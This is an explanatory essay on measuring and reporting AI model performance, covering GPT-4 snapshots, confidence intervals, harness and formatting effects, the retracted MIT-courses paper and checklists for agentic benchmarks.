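The name "GPT-4" covers several versions, so a claim should give the dated version, called a snapshot, and the date of the test. Answers can change even when the score is fairly stable. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on American medical licensing questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI kept each snapshot available for only a few months, and nobody could repeat an experiment on it after that. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but thought that OpenAI's lack of release notes might be the more important problem.

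The number of attempts can change a comparison between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on HumanEval with a plain prompt and 65.8% with CodeT, a method in which the model writes many solutions and its own tests, then uses the tests to choose a solution. GPT-4 scored 67.0%, which is 19 points above the first score but only 1.2 points, or about two tasks, above the second. The model itself had improved substantially, but someone already using GPT-3.5 with CodeT, the best existing system, would have gained little on this benchmark by switching to GPT-4.

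OpenAI handled contamination well for GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It deliberately included some of the benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's training data, and marked the score with an asterisk and explained why. Accidental contamination is harder to check for. AI Snake Oil identified no clean way to divide non-coding benchmarks by date, though exams with new questions every year, such as the German medical exam, can be divided this way. Where no good check exists, the claim should report that.

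Reiter observes in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that many evaluators choose HumanEval over SWE-bench because SWE-bench is complicated and expensive to run. That choice is reasonable for a claim about short Python functions, but not for one about software development.

### How precise the scores are

Suppose a benchmark's n tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, and the model solves a share p of them. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is

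standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of GPT-4's 67.0% score on 164 tasks is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 164), or about 3.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 67.0% ± 7.2 points, or roughly 60% to 74%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and a margin of 3 points would have required about 940 tasks.

This formula works badly for very low scores. For three of 45 hard LeetCode problems, it gives 6.7% ± 7.3 points, a range that includes impossible negative success rates. The Wilson interval avoids this by including only the true success rates that are compatible with the result. If the true rate were 17.9%, the standard error would be 5.7 points, and the observed 6.7% would lie 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. If the true rate were 2.3%, the observed 6.7% would lie 1.96 standard errors above it. The interval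 therefore runs from about 2% to 18%. The table uses this method for all four scores.

| Test | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | About 110 of 164 | 67% | 60% to 74% |
| LeetCode, easy | 31 of 41 | 76% | 61% to 86% |
| LeetCode, medium | 21 of 80 | 26% | 18% to 37% |
| LeetCode, hard | 3 of 45 | 7% | 2% to 18% |

The drop from easy to hard problems is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on the hard problems, three solved to none, is less certain. If the two models took the same problems and were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. GPT-4 would then be the one to solve all three one time in eight.

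The bar exam score is also less precise than it looks. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or roughly 10 points on the exam's scale. A total between 288 and 308 passes in every state that uses the exam, but under Martínez's estimates of the average and spread of first-time candidates' scores, that range runs from about the 50th percentile to the 73rd. The calculation is rough because examiners balance the topics in each exam and don't pick questions at random.

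OpenAI's main tables of results contain no confidence intervals, though a footnote warns that the percentiles for the two AMC mathematics contests are very uncertain. Leaving out intervals was normal. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. METR did better by publishing Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon with a 95% confidence interval.

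### What the intervals leave out

These intervals cover only chance variation in which tasks the benchmark contains and which answers the model produces. They don't cover contamination, weak tests, or the choice of harness. Changing the harness moved one GPT-4 version's HumanEval score by 18 points, more than twice the 7-point margin. A larger benchmark with the same faults would narrow the interval without correcting the score.

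Running the model more times on each task reduces only part of the uncertainty. If a model always solves two thirds of the tasks and always fails the rest, a hundred attempts per task would give the same score as one, and the margin of error from the choice of tasks would stay at about 7 points.

The assumption of a random sample is also doubtful. Researchers wrote HumanEval's tasks by hand rather than drawing them from a larger pool. More than a third of SWE-bench's tasks come from Django. A model that handles Django code well will probably do better on many of them, so a confidence interval that treats every task as independent is too narrow for a claim about software projects in general. The choice of tasks adds no uncertainty to a claim about the model's results on those tasks alone, but few readers are interested only in HumanEval's 164 functions.

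### Code that seemed to get worse

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They tested programming on LeetCode's 50 newest easy problems, which were unlikely to be in the training data because their earliest public solutions dated from December 2022. They asked for code only and sent each reply unchanged to LeetCode's automatic judge.

As in Hajali and Budvytis's HumanEval tests, the trouble was formatting. The June version of GPT-4 usually put formatting marks around its program, so LeetCode rejected the reply whatever the program was like. The researchers also submitted the programs without the extra text:

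| Model and submission | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole reply | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, code only | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, whole reply | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, code only | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's programs were, if anything, better in June, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. The 18-point rise, from 52% to 70%, comes from nine problems, and the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points if we treat the two runs as separate samples.

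Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier version of the paper because it did not check whether the code itself was correct. They distinguish a model's capability, which it gets mainly from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which developers often change through cheaper training afterwards. The June update changed GPT-4's behaviour, which still mattered because software that ran the replies directly would have stopped working. A good report gives one figure for the reply as the user receives it and another for the code inside.

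The paper's mathematics test had a different fault. The researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Futurism's *Model Behavior* quotes the original result, a fall in GPT-4's accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" whether or not the number was, while the June version almost always answered "not prime". In most cases, neither version did the calculation. The March version listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without trying them.

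Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 non-prime numbers in their revised paper, and the drop in GPT-4's accuracy became smaller, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Answering "not prime" every time would score 50%. Easy questions may explain part of the March version's remaining lead. The new numbers were chosen at random from the non-primes, so many were even or ended in 5, and the last digit alone showed that they weren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided this problem by excluding every number with a prime factor below 30.

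Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was getting better or worse.

### The perfect score on MIT's courses

Zhang and colleagues collected 4,550 questions from problem sets and exams in 30 MIT courses. They tested GPT-4 on 288 questions without images and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. GPT-4 scored 90% with a plain prompt, 93% with solved examples in the prompt, 95% when it also reasoned step by step, 97% when it criticised its own answers, and 100% when the prompt also told it to answer as a named expert.

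Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper the day after it came out and found that at least ten questions were impossible to answer because they lacked necessary information. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes their findings in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!* (2023). One question was a variation on "problem 2", which was not included, and another was a statement that asked nothing. Even if GPT-4 had solved every other question, it could have scored at most 278 of 288, or 96.5%.

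The students traced the perfect score to two main faults. The solved examples in each prompt came from the same collection of questions, chosen for their similarity to the one being tested. Many were nearly identical to it, so GPT-4 received the solution along with the question. The grading code also used the official answer to decide whether GPT-4 should try again:

1. GPT-4 answers the question in the role of one expert.
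2. GPT-4 compares this answer with the official solution and marks it.
3. If the mark is "wrong", the code tries a second prompt and then a third.
4. If all three fail, GPT-4 criticises and revises its answer up to twice, with a new mark each time.
5. The code repeats the process for two more experts.

This procedure allows up to 15 marked attempts per question. Multiple-choice questions made up 16% of the test. On a question with four options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer in 15 attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.75^15). If each new method only retries the questions that earlier methods failed, the total score cannot fall, so a steady rise from 90% to 100% is weak evidence that the methods helped.

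The code also passed the expert's name and the question to the plain-prompt function in the wrong order. The resulting prompt described GPT-4 as the exam question and gave it an expert's name to answer. GPT-4 could sometimes have worked out what to do, because the question's text still appeared in the prompt.

Chowdhuri and colleagues reran the plain-prompt test and graded 96 answers by hand, with help from volunteers with doctoral-level knowledge. In their preliminary grading, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect. The rest were either mostly correct or answers to invalid questions. Even if all the remaining 10% counted as correct, the score would be 68%, far below the 90% GPT-4 gave when it graded its own answers.

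Iddo Drori, the paper's senior author, withdrew it on 24 June 2023, nine days after posting it. He said the authors lacked permission to release the data, and did not cite faulty grading. In a statement quoted by Wccftech (2023), three of his co-authors, all MIT professors, said he had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and despite knowing of problems. They added, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023) summarises a newspaper report in which one of the three, Armando Solar-Lezama, said Drori had assured him that the course instructors had given permission.

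The students made a narrower claim than the professors did in their last sentence. The students argued that the paper had not shown that GPT-4 could pass the courses, but a sound test might have shown that it could.

### Two sets of guidelines

Bean and colleagues have since made eight recommendations for benchmarks, including defining the ability being tested, choosing representative tasks and making sure the benchmark doesn't accidentally measure anything else. They found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a specific answer format, which can itself be difficult for a model. They advise testing that skill separately and allowing retries for formatting, which would have separated the two effects in the LeetCode experiment. Only 32.4% of the papers they reviewed compared models with people.

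These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If experts disagree this often about what papers report, the papers are probably unclear.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-part checklist for benchmarks in which a model uses tools over many steps. The first part is task validity, which means that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second is outcome validity, which means that the scoring counts a task as complete if and only if it is. The third part covers how the benchmark's developers report results.

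"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied a checklist for benchmark quality to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. One benchmark, τ-bench, includes airline requests that the model should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A program that returned nothing passed these tasks because it left the ticket alone. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than a system built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a system could score 100% without completing any task.

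Developers can catch many of these faults with little effort. They can run a program that does nothing and see what it scores. They can also check that the test inputs would expose an error. For example, a common function in machine learning replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of models' abilities by 33 percentage points. They picked the ten benchmarks for their popularity and variety, so seven in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general.

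### When a score is too low

A poor harness can also hide an ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using LangChain software to run the searches. The March version scored 1.2% and the June version 37.8%. LangChain required every reply to follow a fixed format. In one published case, the March version correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but LangChain could not parse the reply and returned an error. The 1.2% score reflects how well the March version worked with LangChain, so it is a very poor measure of the model's own ability.

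Low scores need the same details as high ones. GPT-4 Turbo rarely fixed SWE-bench bugs when it had no scaffold and had to answer in a single reply, but this doesn't mean it couldn't fix real bugs.

Researchers who keep revising the prompt until the score rises can overstate a model's ability, as the MIT paper did. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt and settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another, as OpenAI did for most of its exams.

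Claims about what models can't do also need a date. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks more than tripled in eight months. The professors' verdict on MIT's courses is also out of date. Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments* describes a later MIT study, which found that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments.

### GPT-4's two claims, rewritten

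OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. A fuller version would read:

> A pre-release version of GPT-4 with chat training scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. It answered 75.7% of 200 multiple-choice practice questions correctly, averaged over 18 runs without solved examples (95% interval: 70% to 82%). Two of the researchers marked its written answers, without the official training or scaling, and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 6. We found no matching questions in the training data, though our search could have missed reworded copies. There are no official percentiles, but an outside estimate puts the score at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. The exam does not test most of a lawyer's work.

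The HumanEval claim was a single entry in a table: 67.0%, zero-shot. It should have read:

> GPT-4's base model, without chat training, solved 67.0% of HumanEval's 164 tasks with one attempt per task and no solved examples in the prompt (95% interval: 60% to 74%). Each task asks for a short Python function that rarely depends on other code. Each task has only a few tests, and some incorrect programs pass them. A quarter of the tasks matched text in the training data; without those tasks, the score was 65.6%. Other prompts or versions of GPT-4 may score differently. This result does not measure work on larger programs or existing software projects.

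OpenAI could have written nearly all of this in March 2023. The main exceptions are the 62nd percentile, which Martínez estimated later, and the evidence that HumanEval's tests accept wrong programs, which Liu and colleagues published that year. At launch, OpenAI could have left out the bar exam percentile. A headline can omit the details and still be accurate, as in "GPT-4 passes a simulated bar exam" or "GPT-4 solves two thirds of a set of short Python exercises".
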